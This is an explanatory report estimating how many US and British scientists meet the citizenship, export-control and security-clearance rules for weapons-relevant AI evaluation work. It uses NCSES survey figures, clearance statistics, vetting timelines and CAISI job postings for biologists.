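# How Many Experts Are Eligible and Clearable for Weapons-Relevant AI Assessment in the United States and Britain

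## Which experts the rules let in

Weapons-relevant AI assessment tests whether an AI system could materially help someone make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. In a typical test, specialists ask a model hard laboratory questions and compare its answers with their own, or give it software and see which security holes it can find and exploit. Governments do some of this testing through dedicated institutes. The United States has CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre known until 2026 as CAISI, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). AI companies also test their own models before release, and both companies and governments bring in specialist contractors. According to *Careers at CAISSI*, a web page that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated on 30 September 2026, the centre's chemistry and biology team writes benchmarks and evaluates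 how well models predict and design biological molecules. Its cyber team tests offensive skills such as vulnerability research and exploit development. Leading AI companies voluntarily work with the centre to test their most capable models before release.

Much weapons-relevant AI assessment needs no security clearance. Anyone with the right training can write test questions from the published literature, grade a model's answers, or run a study in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a chatbot. Assessors need clearance when they compare a model's output with secret knowledge, such as real weapon designs or intelligence about what a hostile state can already do. Nuclear work needs it soonest, because US law treats information on nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Nationality rules cover more jobs than clearance rules, though. NIST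 says employment at CAISI requires US citizenship, with no exception for unclassified work.

The number of experts who can do a given piece of assessment depends on which rule governs it. The rules define five groups, each contained in the one before: all qualified experts in the country, those whom export-control law does not exclude as foreign persons, citizens, people who could get a clearance, and people who hold one now.

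### The rule behind each group

US export-control law defines a "foreign person" as roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected refugee or asylee, regardless of birthplace. This definition applies under both the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items. If a laboratory in Boston shows controlled technical data to a postdoctoral researcher on a student or work visa, the law treats that as an export to the researcher's home country. The laboratory can apply for a licence to share the data, so visa holders are excluded by default but not absolutely. The controls don't cover published information or most openly published university research, so a visa holder can still help build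 a benchmark from journal articles. The foreign-person category is also at issue in the June 2026 export order, which has its own section below.

The citizenship requirement, which also excludes green-card holders, comes from two executive orders. Executive Order 11935 of 1976 restricts most federal civil service appointments to citizens and nationals, whether or not the job involves secrets. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 makes only citizens eligible for regular access to classified information.

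Executive Order 12968 lets an agency with compelling reasons give a non-citizen employee with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project or contract. The information can be no more sensitive than what the US government would release to the employee's own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the employee's life. For contractors' staff, this permission is called a limited access authorization, and it does not cover Top Secret or intelligence material. A Canadian or British chemist could plausibly get one, but it would not give access to the most sensitive weapons work. The estimates here treat regular classified access as open only to citizens.

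A citizen is clearable if he or she would probably pass vetting. Adjudicators apply thirteen guidelines, in force since 2017 as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. They judge the person as a whole and resolve doubts in favour of national security. Two of the guidelines bear directly on scientists born abroad. Under foreign influence, adjudicators ask whether relatives, friends or property in another country could expose someone to pressure, and the answer depends a good deal on the country. Under foreign preference, they look for conduct that puts another state's interests first, though a second passport alone does not disqualify anyone.

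An expert who is clearable may not be cleared, because nobody can apply for a US clearance on their own. An agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor them. A university virologist with a spotless record may never have held a clearance, because no employer needed her to have one.

The American clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the most tightly held intelligence, requires a further approval beyond Top Secret, and people who have both hold "TS/SCI". The Department of Energy grants its own clearances, L and Q, and Q covers the most sensitive nuclear weapon data.

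In Britain the main clearance levels are the Counter-Terrorist Check, Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). SC allows regular access to material marked SECRET, DV allows frequent unsupervised access to TOP SECRET, and both have an enhanced form for particular posts. British vetting has no single citizens-only rule like the American one. The department that owns a post decides which nationalities may apply, and vetting officers also expect a minimum period of residence.

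### What the American surveys count

No survey counts experts by whether they could pass vetting, so any estimate has to start from citizenship. The main figures come from three surveys run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistics agency. The surveys cover similar subjects, and mixing them up produces errors of tens of percentage points.

NCSES's *Survey of Earned Doctorates* is a yearly census of everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university. In the academic year 2024 there were 58,131 such people, of whom 91.5% responded. The survey measures how many new experts qualify each year and records their citizenship at graduation. It excludes professional degrees such as the MD and the doctorate in veterinary medicine, so a physician who studies dangerous viruses but has no PhD is not counted.

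The published tables from this census usually put citizens and permanent residents in one column. For 2024, NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status* lists 36,062 citizens and permanent residents and 19,371 temporary visa holders, which leaves about 2,700 graduates in neither column. Treating everyone in the combined column as a citizen overstates the pool for any classified job. For export control, the combined column is nearly the right one, since permanent residents are not foreign persons.

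NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* measures the stock of people who already have doctorates. It follows a sample of about 125,000 people under 76 with American research doctorates in science, engineering or health, and 65% of them responded in 2023. It is useful because it separates native-born citizens, naturalised citizens, permanent residents and temporary residents in each field. It leaves out everyone who trained abroad, such as a virologist with a doctorate from Oxford or Wuhan who now works in Maryland, and anyone who graduated after June 2021. Both omissions probably make the share of Americans in the pool look higher than it is.

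NCSES's National Survey of College Graduates fills the first of these gaps. It covers US residents under 76 with at least a bachelor's degree, wherever they studied, because its sample comes from the Census Bureau's general household survey. It is the source of the most widely quoted figure on foreign-born scientists, but it has less detail by field than the doctorate survey. The Census Bureau collected a newer round between September 2025 and January 2026, but the national figures published in 2026 still use the 2023 round.

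Publications define "foreign-born" differently. The National Science Board's *Indicators* reports apply the term to anyone born outside the United States and its territories, whatever their citizenship. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Foreign-Born Workers* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which someone born in Frankfurt to an American parent is native-born. The Coleridge Initiative (2024), reviewing federal survey data on foreign-born scientists and engineers, warned that such differences make the surveys hard to compare.

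The number of experts also depends on whether they are counted by field of degree or by occupation. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* lists 31,050 employed people with American doctorates in computer science. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and citizenship status* lists 66,200 doctorate holders working as computer and information scientists, not counting university teachers. Physicists and mathematicians who moved into computing account for some of the difference. Either count is valid, but an estimate has to use the same one throughout.

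### The national picture in 2023

In 2023, 46% of science and engineering workers with doctorates in the United States were foreign-born, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*. The share was 57% among doctoral computer and mathematical scientists and 58% among doctoral engineers. If applied to all doctoral science and engineering workers, the foreign-person rule would exclude only about 10%, the share who were temporary residents.

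The citizenship rule removes more people, but far fewer than the 46% who are foreign-born, because many of them have become citizens. Across all college-level degrees, the National Science Board found that 55% of foreign-born science and engineering workers were naturalised citizens, 21% were permanent residents and 24% held temporary visas. If the 55% also holds for people with doctorates, about 79% of doctoral science and engineering workers are citizens, counting the 54% born in the country and 55% of the other 46%. The board's figures for two large groups are lower, at 71% of doctoral computer and mathematical scientists and 73% of doctoral engineers.

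The other sources give different answers because they count different people.

| Who is counted | Foreign-born | Citizens | Temporary visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral science and engineering workers, trained anywhere, 2023 | 46% | about 79% (derived above) | 10% |
| US-trained doctorates in science and engineering occupations, 2023 | 42% | 82% | 6% |
| US-trained doctorates in any job, 2023 | 38% | 85% | 4% |
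| New US doctorates in science and engineering, 2024 | not shown | combined with permanent residents | 38% |

The second and third rows are calculated from the two NCSES tables of doctorate holders, counting everyone who is not a native-born citizen as foreign-born. Comparison with the top row shows that, with occupations held the same, including foreign-trained scientists raises the share on temporary visas from about 6% to 10%, though sampling differences may explain part of the increase. The last row shows that figures for new graduates are a poor guide to the workforce. The share on temporary visas among 2024 graduates is nearly four times the share in the workforce, partly because some graduates leave and partly because many who stay get green cards and later citizenship. The National Science Board reports that roughly three-quarters of temporary visa holders with American science and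 engineering doctorates were still in the country five years after graduating, and about two-thirds after ten.

The fullest breakdown of naturalisation is Table TAL-6 of the 2026 *Indicators*, which NCSES's *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026) sets out by country of origin. The first column counts all foreign-born workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The next, headed "Native-born U.S. citizen", counts those born abroad to American parents. Germany has the most of these. Of the 151,403 German-born STEM workers, 93,598 were American citizens from birth, many presumably children of US military families. The remaining columns cover naturalised citizens and non-citizens.

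The table's rows add up to 7.79 million foreign-born STEM workers, of whom 4.07 million are naturalised citizens, 0.43 million are citizens by birth and 3.29 million are not citizens. These shares agree with the 52%, 5% and 42% in the National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026). So about 58% of these workers can meet a citizens-only rule.

STEM here includes nurses, carpenters and electricians, and only about a third of the foreign-born workers in the table are in science and engineering occupations proper. The STEM figure alone would be a poor guide to virologists, but other sources give similar figures. Naturalised citizens are 52% of foreign-born STEM workers and 55% of foreign-born science and engineering workers with a degree. Among foreign-born people with American doctorates, they are 57% of those in science and engineering occupations and 61% of those in any job. A national figure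 between 50% and 60% looks safe for doctoral scientists as a whole, but not for any single field.

### Working out who is left

The commonest mistake is to read "foreign-born" as "not a citizen". Take 1,000 experts, of whom 450 are foreign-born, and suppose that 60% of those 450 have naturalised. That makes 270 naturalised citizens and 180 non-citizens. The number of citizens is 550 plus 270, or 820. Someone who simply subtracts the foreign-born gets 550 and loses a third of the eligible pool. In general, if *f* is the foreign-born share and *n* the share of the foreign-born who are citizens, then

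citizens = all experts × (1 − *f* + *f* × *n*)

and with these numbers the bracket comes to 0.82.

If the 180 non-citizens among the same 1,000 experts divide between green cards and temporary visas in the national proportion of 21 to 24, about 84 are permanent residents and 96 are foreign persons. That leaves 904 experts after the export-control step, of whom 820 (91%) are citizens. The clearable group is the citizens who would pass vetting. If 90% would pass, a round number chosen only for illustration, 738 would be clearable. The cleared group is smaller still, and its size depends more on employer sponsorship than on the experts themselves.

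Each percentage in the chain has to be a share of the people left after the previous step. Citizens are 82% of the original 1,000, or 820 people. Multiplying the remaining 904 by 82% gives 741, about 80 too few, because it removes the visa holders twice.

Multiplication also goes wrong when the share comes from a different population, because citizenship varies with field and employer. In the NCSES figures by field of doctorate, citizens are 93% of employed people with American doctorates in microbiological sciences and 67% of those in computer science, so a national rate would understate the number of citizens in the first group and overstate it in the second. NCSES's *STEM workforce and the educational attainment, citizenship status, and country or economy* (2026) puts naturalised citizens at 72% of foreign-born STEM workers in public administration and 48% in professional, scientific and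 technical services. Government hiring rules have presumably filtered out some non-citizens already, so applying the national citizenship share to scientists on the federal payroll would filter them a second time.

Senior experts are also more likely to be citizens than people a few years out of their doctorates, because naturalisation normally takes five years as a permanent resident, on top of the years spent getting a green card. A post that asks for ten years' experience will therefore draw on a pool with a higher share of citizens than the field as a whole.

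The link between naturalisation and vetting outcomes is the hardest dependence to measure. In the TAL-6 figures, 75% of Russian-born and 70% of Iranian-born STEM workers are naturalised, against 51% of those born in China and 40% of those born in India. Many Russian- and Iranian-born scientists therefore meet the citizenship requirement, but their relatives abroad are likely to worry adjudicators most. A single pass rate for all citizens would miss this difference. If, using invented rates, 95% of the 550 native-born experts in the example passed but only 75% of the 270 naturalised ones did, 725 would be clearable. Applying 95% to everyone gives 779. The gap of 54 is modest in a pool of this size, but it widens as the naturalised share grows, and in computer science nearly half of the citizens with American doctorates are naturalised.

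## How many Americans pass security vetting

The worked example in the last section assumed a round 90% pass rate for citizens. The US government doesn't publish an actual pass rate, so any estimate for scientists has to be inferred from what it does publish, which is counts of clearance holders, denial figures from some agencies in some years, and waiting times.

### The published counts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees clearances across the executive branch and reports the totals to Congress. It counts people as "eligible" if they passed an investigation and received a favourable decision, and as "in access" if security staff have also briefed them and given them access to classified material. A soldier whose unit might need secrets at short notice can be eligible for years without access.

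ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* put the number of people eligible for access to classified information at 4,030,625 on 1 October 2017, of whom 2,831,941 had access. Two years later, 4,243,937 were eligible and 2,949,756 had access, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The Federation of American Scientists post *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016) gives an earlier peak of 5.1 million eligible people in 2013.

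About 1.38 million of those eligible in 2019 were eligible at Top Secret, and 497,271 of these worked for contractors. ODNI sorts people by employer and clearance level but not by profession, degree or birthplace, so its tables can't show how many virologists or cryptographers hold a clearance.

Agencies approved 597,423 clearances in the fiscal year ending September 2017 and 964,138 in the one ending September 2019. Both totals include renewals as well as first clearances, because ODNI could not separate the two in some of its databases. Much of the increase came from a drive to work through a backlog of investigations.

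Counts published since then cover a narrower group. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, reports the cleared population of only the Defense Department, now called the Department of War. Its chart leaves out four intelligence agencies that the department oversees, including the National Security Agency, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The latest edition with the numbers printed as text is the council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY23 Q4* (2023). ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, has published a reading of the chart for early fiscal 2026.

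| Date | Who is counted | Eligible | In access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2017 | Whole government | 4.03 million | 2.83 million | ODNI |
| 1 October 2019 | Whole government | 4.24 million | 2.95 million | ODNI |
| September 2023 | Defense Department | 5.17 million | 2.44 million | Performance Accountability Council |
| Early fiscal 2026 | Department of War | about 5.5 million | 2.2–2.4 million | ClearanceJobs |

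The Defense Department now reports more eligible people than the whole government did in 2019. Most of the growth came between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021, when the department's count of people who were eligible but not in access rose from 1.33 million to 2.37 million, while the number in access fell. The department did not recruit a million people that year, so a change in record-keeping is the more likely cause. The Performance Accountability Council also says that its count includes people who have left but whose eligibility has not lapsed. The in-access figure is the better guide to how many people work with secrets now.

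Section 3104 of Title 50 of the US Code, in FindLaw's copy from January 2024, requires the President to report each year how many employees and contractors hold clearances at each level and how many were approved. The Director of National Intelligence must also report, for every intelligence agency, the number of favourable and unfavourable decisions, the percentage of investigations that ended in denial or revocation, and the causes of delays longer than a year. Both reports must be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex. The section requires that they go to Congress but not that they be published. The director's office (ODNI) blacked out the denial percentages in the public copy of its 2019 report, and according to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a blog post by the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, the public series stops with that report.

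The underlying data are also poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and judged 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). Of 28 figures on the size of the cleared population, 14 were inaccurate and 10 incomplete. GAO compared two fields of a form in which agencies had to enter the same number, and the entries often disagreed. ODNI built its 2017 and 2019 totals from clearance databases and removed the duplicates, so the finding does not apply directly to them.

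### Denials by agency

In its 2017 report, ODNI listed denial rates for ten intelligence agencies, which it identified only by number. Six denied 0.2% or fewer of first-time applicants. The other four denied 2.6%, 4.6%, 5.6% and 5.9%. Revocation rates ranged from zero to 2.3%. Revocations mostly follow a review of someone who already holds a clearance.

ODNI attributes the spread in denial rates to differences in agency procedure. Some agencies first run a separate check on whether a person is suitable for federal employment and drop the case if they find an automatic disqualifier, so they record no clearance denial. Other agencies carry every case through to a clearance decision and so report more denials. An agency with a denial rate of 0.1% may therefore be turning away as many people as one with a rate of 5%.

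The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets most of the Pentagon's staff and contractors, handles far more cases. *Security Clearance Denial Rates* cites a DCSA figure of 836,461 cases decided in fiscal 2021, with 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2%. That rate understates how often newcomers fail because it includes people the government had cleared before. DCSA (2025) reports about 722,800 decisions for fiscal 2025.

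Better figures may not be available for years. In 2014, GAO recommended that the Director of National Intelligence have agencies collect data on clearance revocations and appeals. GAO (2024) still listed the recommendation as open.

### From application to decision

Once sponsored by an employer, an applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drugs and arrests. The sponsor's security office checks it and sends it to an investigating agency, usually DCSA, which conducts about 95% of federal background investigations. In the spring of 2026, investigators sent back 2.9% of cases for correction, which took an average of 12.5 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

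Investigators then check police, court and credit records and confirm the applicant's jobs and degrees. For Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know him or her. The file goes to an adjudicator, who compares it with the thirteen guidelines. In some of the simpler cases software decides, through a service that 39 agencies now use.

When a file raises a concern, the adjudicator weighs it against the rest of the applicant's life. ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2024) lists the factors, including how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, whether the person has changed since, and whether the matter leaves them open to pressure. A chemist who defaulted on a loan at 24 and repaid it by 30 will usually get a clearance, but may be denied one for hiding the default on the questionnaire, because concealment counts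 against an applicant under the personal conduct guideline.

An applicant who receives an unfavourable decision gets a written statement of reasons and can contest it. Contractors' employees can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and either side can appeal the judge's decision to the office's Appeal Board. Automated checks of public and government records continue for as long as a person holds a clearance.

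### Relatives abroad and second passports

A relative abroad does not by itself disqualify an applicant under the foreign influence guideline. Adjudicators consider how close the relationship is and whether the country's government is known to target Americans for secrets. They weigh these factors against the applicant's ties to the United States. A long career, a home and children there may satisfy them that the applicant would put American interests ahead of the foreign tie.

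Suppose a virologist was born in Tehran, became an American citizen fifteen years ago and phones her parents in Iran every week. Her sister in Toronto would hardly matter, but her parents would, because Iran is hostile to the United States and could threaten them to pressure her. The Appeal Board has held that an applicant with close family in a hostile country carries a heavy burden of persuasion. If she came from Lyon and her parents still lived there, she would probably pass with little trouble.

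Dual nationality matters less. A second nationality that someone has only through birth or parentage does not raise concern under the foreign preference guideline, but seeking another country's citizenship, hiding a foreign passport from security officials, or taking a post in a foreign government does. The virologist may still hold Iranian nationality, since Iran makes it hard to give up. She should declare any Iranian passport and use her American one when she enters or leaves the United States.

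ClearanceJobs's counts of denied contractor cases by guideline, taken from the hearings office's records, match this ranking. Foreign influence figured in 64 denials in 2022 and 61 in 2023, foreign preference in 8 and 6, and financial problems in 624 and 602. One case can involve several guidelines, so adding these counts doesn't give the number of people denied. ClearanceJobs also reports that 720 appeals ended in denial and 230 in a clearance, but it doesn't break down the successes by guideline, so its figures don't give a success rate for foreign-influence cases.

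Foreign influence accounts for 61 cases a year and money for about 600, but anyone can have debts, whereas foreign influence mainly concerns people with close ties abroad. If naturalised citizens made up a tenth of contractor applicants and accounted for all the foreign-influence cases, a naturalised applicant would be about as likely to lose a clearance over foreign influence as the average applicant is over money. Both conditions are assumptions. Some of those cases must involve native-born Americans, such as those with foreign spouses, which would lower the risk for naturalised applicants.

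Foreign ties also slow vetting. ODNI found that 970 (67.8%) of the intelligence agencies' cases that took more than a year in fiscal 2017 involved several problems. In the rest, foreign influence was the most common cause of delay, ahead of financial problems. Many naturalised scientists who pass will therefore have waited longer than their colleagues.

### Who never reaches a decision

The denial rates of 0.2% and 5.9% cover only people whom an employer chose to sponsor, who agreed to apply, and who completed the process, so neither rate means that 94% or more of American scientists could get a clearance.

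Employers screen candidates before vetting begins. Vetting takes months, so a contractor with two equally good candidates has a reason to sponsor the one who looks likely to clear faster. A hiring manager who learns that a computer scientist's parents live in Beijing may choose someone else, and that decision won't appear in any statistics.

Some people also rule themselves out. Someone who uses cannabis legally under state law has good reason not to apply for a job that requires a clearance, and those who do apply are sometimes denied over their cannabis use. ClearanceJobs found that drug-related denials usually involved people who had not disclosed their drug use as required, or who said they planned to continue because their state allowed it.

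Withdrawals are harder to interpret. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process. Those who have clean records but lost patience with the process are still clearable in the sense used here, while those who left because an investigator found something are not. Agencies do not publish the proportion in each group.

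The mix of cases also matters, because most of the people DCSA vets are soldiers, civilian officials and contractors' staff, whose files differ from a senior academic biologist's. The biologist has foreign co-authors, former students in a dozen countries, conference travel and perhaps a visiting post in Shanghai. The foreign influence guideline covers professional associates as well as family, so even a native-born professor has more to explain than a 19-year-old recruit.

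A rough correction is possible. Let *d* be the share of decided cases that end in denial, and let *s* be the share of scientists who would fail but who drop out, or are passed over, before any decision. The share who could pass is then

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*)

Figures from the intelligence agencies and DCSA put *d* between about 0.2% and 5.9%. There is no published figure for *s*. If we guess that it is between 2% and 7% for native-born scientists, the formula gives a pass rate of 88% to 98%.

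### A worked range for citizens

There is no denial rate for naturalised scientists, so the table below uses assumed pass rates throughout. The favourable case assumes that 98% of native-born and 92% of naturalised citizens would pass. The middle case assumes 93% and 80%, and the severe case 88% and 60%. At 60%, vetting or an employer's fear of it would stop two in five naturalised scientists.

| Share of citizens in the field who are naturalised | Favourable case | Middle case | Severe case |
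|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 92% | 85% |
| 30% | 96% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% | 74% |

The 30% row is close to the national figure, since about 29% of citizens with American doctorates in science and engineering occupations are naturalised. In that row, 80% to 96% of citizens would pass, with a middle estimate of 89%. Computer science is close to the bottom row, where a quarter of all citizens would fail in the severe case. The pass rate for naturalised citizens is the weakest part of the estimate. In the 30% row, raising it from 60% to 92% while keeping the native-born rate at 88% raises the overall pass rate from 80% to 89%.

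The link between naturalisation and vetting, described earlier, can distort an estimate that uses one average pass rate. Suppose, again as an assumption, that 60% of Iranian-born citizens and 90% of Indian-born citizens would pass vetting. Of 100 scientists born in each country, about 70 and 40 respectively are citizens, and 42 and 36 would pass. In total, 78 of the 110 citizens, or 71%, would be clearable. Applying the simple average of 75% would give 82 or 83. The error is small here, but the simple average gives an overestimate whenever the countries whose scientists naturalise most also have the lowest pass rates.

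Senior naturalised applicants, by contrast, have better chances than the average naturalised applicant. A scientist who naturalised twenty-five years ago has deeper roots in the United States, and often fewer close relatives abroad, than one who naturalised recently. The severe case therefore probably understates the pool for senior posts.

### How long a clearance takes

The Performance Accountability Council projected that a first Top Secret clearance would take about 146 days on average in April to June 2026, from the start of the paperwork to the decision. The figure was 148 days in the previous quarter and 205 in the last three months of 2025. The council's target is 75 days. In the last quarter of 2025, contractors' employees waited longer than the government-wide average, at 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance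 q1 2026 update* (2026).

All these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The council has begun to report the investigation stage for every case, and in the spring of 2026 Top Secret-level investigations averaged 82 days, compared with 67 when the slowest tenth was excluded. If the other stages lengthen in the same proportion, the whole process averages closer to 180 days than 146 when every case is counted. Naturalised scientists with family abroad are probably over-represented in the missing tenth, because foreign influence is a common cause of long delays.

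Older figures were also too low because of how DCSA excluded slow cases. It was supposed to remove the 10% of cases with the longest total times and average the rest. From fiscal 2020 it also removed the slowest 10% within each stage, so it dropped different cases from each average. GAO found that this shortened the reported times for more than a hundred agencies until DCSA changed its method for fiscal 2025. The official times also left out the days an applicant spent filling in and correcting the form, which could add up to fifteen days.

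Waiting times could rise again. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the number of unfinished DCSA investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the spring quarter, although its main report for that quarter gives 121,000. Part of the growth came from follow-up on alerts about people who already hold clearances. DCSA was using AI in background checks by June 2026, but the council's figures do not separate the effect of AI from that of other reforms.

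The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers who go through vetting start on a preliminary determination, before the final decision. Agencies base the preliminary determination on a clean questionnaire, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. For Top Secret-level posts, it took about 24 days in the spring of 2026. The 80% figure is rough because only about half of agencies had supplied data the quarter before. An assessor who starts this way can test a model on unclassified questions but may have to wait for the final decision before comparing its answers with classified intelligence.

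Someone who is already cleared can move much faster. Within the Department of War, DCSA takes up to two days to accept a person whom another part of the department has vetted at the same level or higher. A project that needs a TS/SCI holder next week can therefore recruit only people who are already cleared, while one that can wait half a year can also consider the much larger clearable group.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026. If all of them needed Top Secret clearance and waited the average 146 days, their waits would total about 100 person-years.

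## A US government biologist

In the spring of 2026, CAISI advertised for a biologist to lead its chemical and biological tests of large language models. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, which a job board republished on 1 May 2026, requires applicants to be US citizens and to already hold a TS/SCI clearance, because the work needs "immediate access to classified intelligence". The clearance is a "selective placement factor", which means the agency won't consider applicants without it, so a virologist who would pass vetting easily but has never held a clearance can't get the job. The job board lists the employer as a Navy command, presumably by mistake, since the duties are CAISI's and another copy with the same clearance condition names NIST.

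The scientific requirements are much looser. Applicants need a degree in biology, agriculture, natural resource management, chemistry or a related subject, but not a doctorate. They must have a year of experience designing, running and interpreting chemical and biological security evaluations of AI systems, at grade GS-12 or GS-14 of the federal pay scale or the equivalent. The person appointed also coordinates evaluations with other agencies and advises CAISI's leaders. The salary is $121,785 to $197,200.

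Three months earlier, NIST's *AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models* (2026) advertised a related job at CAISI, testing models that predict or design biological molecules. The listing ran from 2 to 23 February. Like every CAISI job, it was open only to citizens, but neither the conditions of employment nor the qualifications included a clearance, so uncleared applicants could compete for it. USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, also gives the clearance level in a separate panel (for a genome-editing specialist at NIST, the entry is "Not Required"), so the person hired may still have had to obtain a clearance afterwards.

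The difference is probably because the lead biologist has to know what intelligence agencies believe about real weapons programmes, while someone testing a protein-design model compares its predictions with datasets of measured results, many of which are public.

NIST's *Biologist Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) advertised a similar role at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, leading its assessment of chemical and biological AI models. It listed citizenship as a requirement but not a clearance, and the person could work from anywhere in the country, whereas the 2026 job is in Washington. NIST filled all three jobs under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when there is a severe shortage of candidates. It was already claiming a shortage in 2024, so the clearance condition can't be the whole cause of the shortage. By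 30 September 2026 the chemistry and biology team was not hiring, and NIST gives no reason.

### One year's virologists

American universities awarded 91 research doctorates in virology in the academic year 2024, 23 of them to temporary visa holders and 68 to citizens or permanent residents, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*. If five more of the 91 recipients had held temporary visas, the visa holders' share would have been 31% instead of 25%, so neighbouring fields are a useful check.

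| Field of doctorate, 2024 | Recipients | Temporary visa holders | Citizens and permanent residents | Visa share of those reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 91 | 23 | 68 | 25% |
| Microbiology, general | 258 | 53 | 193 | 22% |
| Immunology | 357 | 59 | 289 | 17% |
| All microbiology and immunology | 1,092 | 194 | 870 | 18% |
| Bioinformatics and computational biology | 344 | 130 | 207 | 39% |
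| All biological and biomedical sciences | 9,797 | 2,383 | 7,094 | 25% |

Virology accounts for about one in twelve doctorates in microbiology and immunology. The fifth row combines two fields in the NCSES table. It is the closest match to the biological-models job, and visa holders are about twice as common there as in microbiology and immunology.

### Why the workforce is more foreign-born than the graduates

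In 2021, 46.6% of life scientists with doctorates in the United States were foreign-born, according to NCSES's *The STEM Labor Force*. That is nearly twice the share of new virologists who hold visas. Accounting for citizenship and place of training narrows the gap.

Some foreign-born scientists are already citizens when they graduate, and many who finish on a visa change status later. Among life scientists with American doctorates in 2023, NCSES counts 110,500 native-born citizens, 32,800 naturalised citizens, 16,550 permanent residents and 8,300 temporary residents. About 34% of these 168,150 people are foreign-born, but only 5% are on temporary visas.

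That still leaves a gap between 34% and 46.6%, probably mostly because NCSES's doctorate surveys leave out scientists who took their doctorates abroad. Their number can be estimated roughly by assuming that nearly all native-born scientists trained in America. The 110,500 native-born scientists in the survey would then be the 53.4% of doctoral life scientists who are not foreign-born, which puts the total at about 207,000. Of these, 168,150 have American doctorates, which leaves about 39,000 trained abroad, or 19%.

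This calculation combines a 2021 percentage with a 2023 count, and the foreign-born share of all doctoral scientists and engineers rose by about three points between those years. If the share among life scientists had reached 50% by 2023, the foreign-trained group would be about 53,000. The survey's June 2021 cut-off also makes the estimate slightly too high, because some of the people counted as foreign-trained are recent American graduates.

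Postdocs give a second way to size the group. A postdoc is a temporary research job that scientists take after the doctorate, and laboratories recruit for it worldwide. FASEB's *International PhDs* (2025), a fact sheet from a federation of American biology societies, puts visa holders at 54.9% of science postdocs in 2022. Only about a third of the science doctorates from American universities go to visa holders. Let *x* be the share of postdocs who trained abroad. If those from American programmes have the same visa mix as the graduates, and everyone trained abroad is on a visa, then

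0.33 × (1 − *x*) + *x* = 0.549

and *x* comes to about 0.33. In biology, where visa holders earn a quarter of American doctorates, the same sum gives 0.40, provided that biology postdocs match the all-science visa share. Both results are probably somewhat high. Foreign graduates have more reason than Americans to take a postdoc, because it usually comes with a visa.

Foreign-trained scientists are therefore roughly a third of postdocs but perhaps a fifth of all doctoral life scientists. The difference is plausible, since many foreign postdocs go home when their contracts end.

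Nobody publishes the share of foreign-trained life scientists who have become citizens. Among foreign-born life scientists with American doctorates, the share is 57%. It should be lower for people trained abroad because many of them arrived recently. The estimates below therefore assume 40%, with a range of 25% to 55%. At 40%, citizens make up about 77% of all doctoral life scientists in the country, compared with 85% of those with American doctorates.

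### From graduates to a working population

Sixty-eight new virologists a year over a thirty-year career gives 2,040 people. This assumes that every class since the mid-1990s was as large as the class of 2024, but earlier ones were probably smaller. If classes grew steadily from half the present size, the average would be 51 and the total 1,530. If they grew from three-quarters, the total would be about 1,790, which is the middle figure here. NCSES changed its list of fields in 2021, so older virology counts may not be comparable enough with the new ones to show how large the earlier classes were.

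Some of the 68 are permanent residents rather than citizens, but this matters little. If a tenth were permanent residents at graduation and naturalised after five years, only about 34 people in the thirty-year population would still lack citizenship.

The 23 visa holders matter more, because some of them stay and naturalise. Of the 194 visa holders who earned doctorates in microbiology and immunology in 2024, 142 had a definite job or postdoc when they graduated, 123 in the United States and 19 abroad, according to NCSES's *Temporary visa holder research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. Fewer settle in the United States than take first jobs there, so later surveys are a better guide to how many stay.

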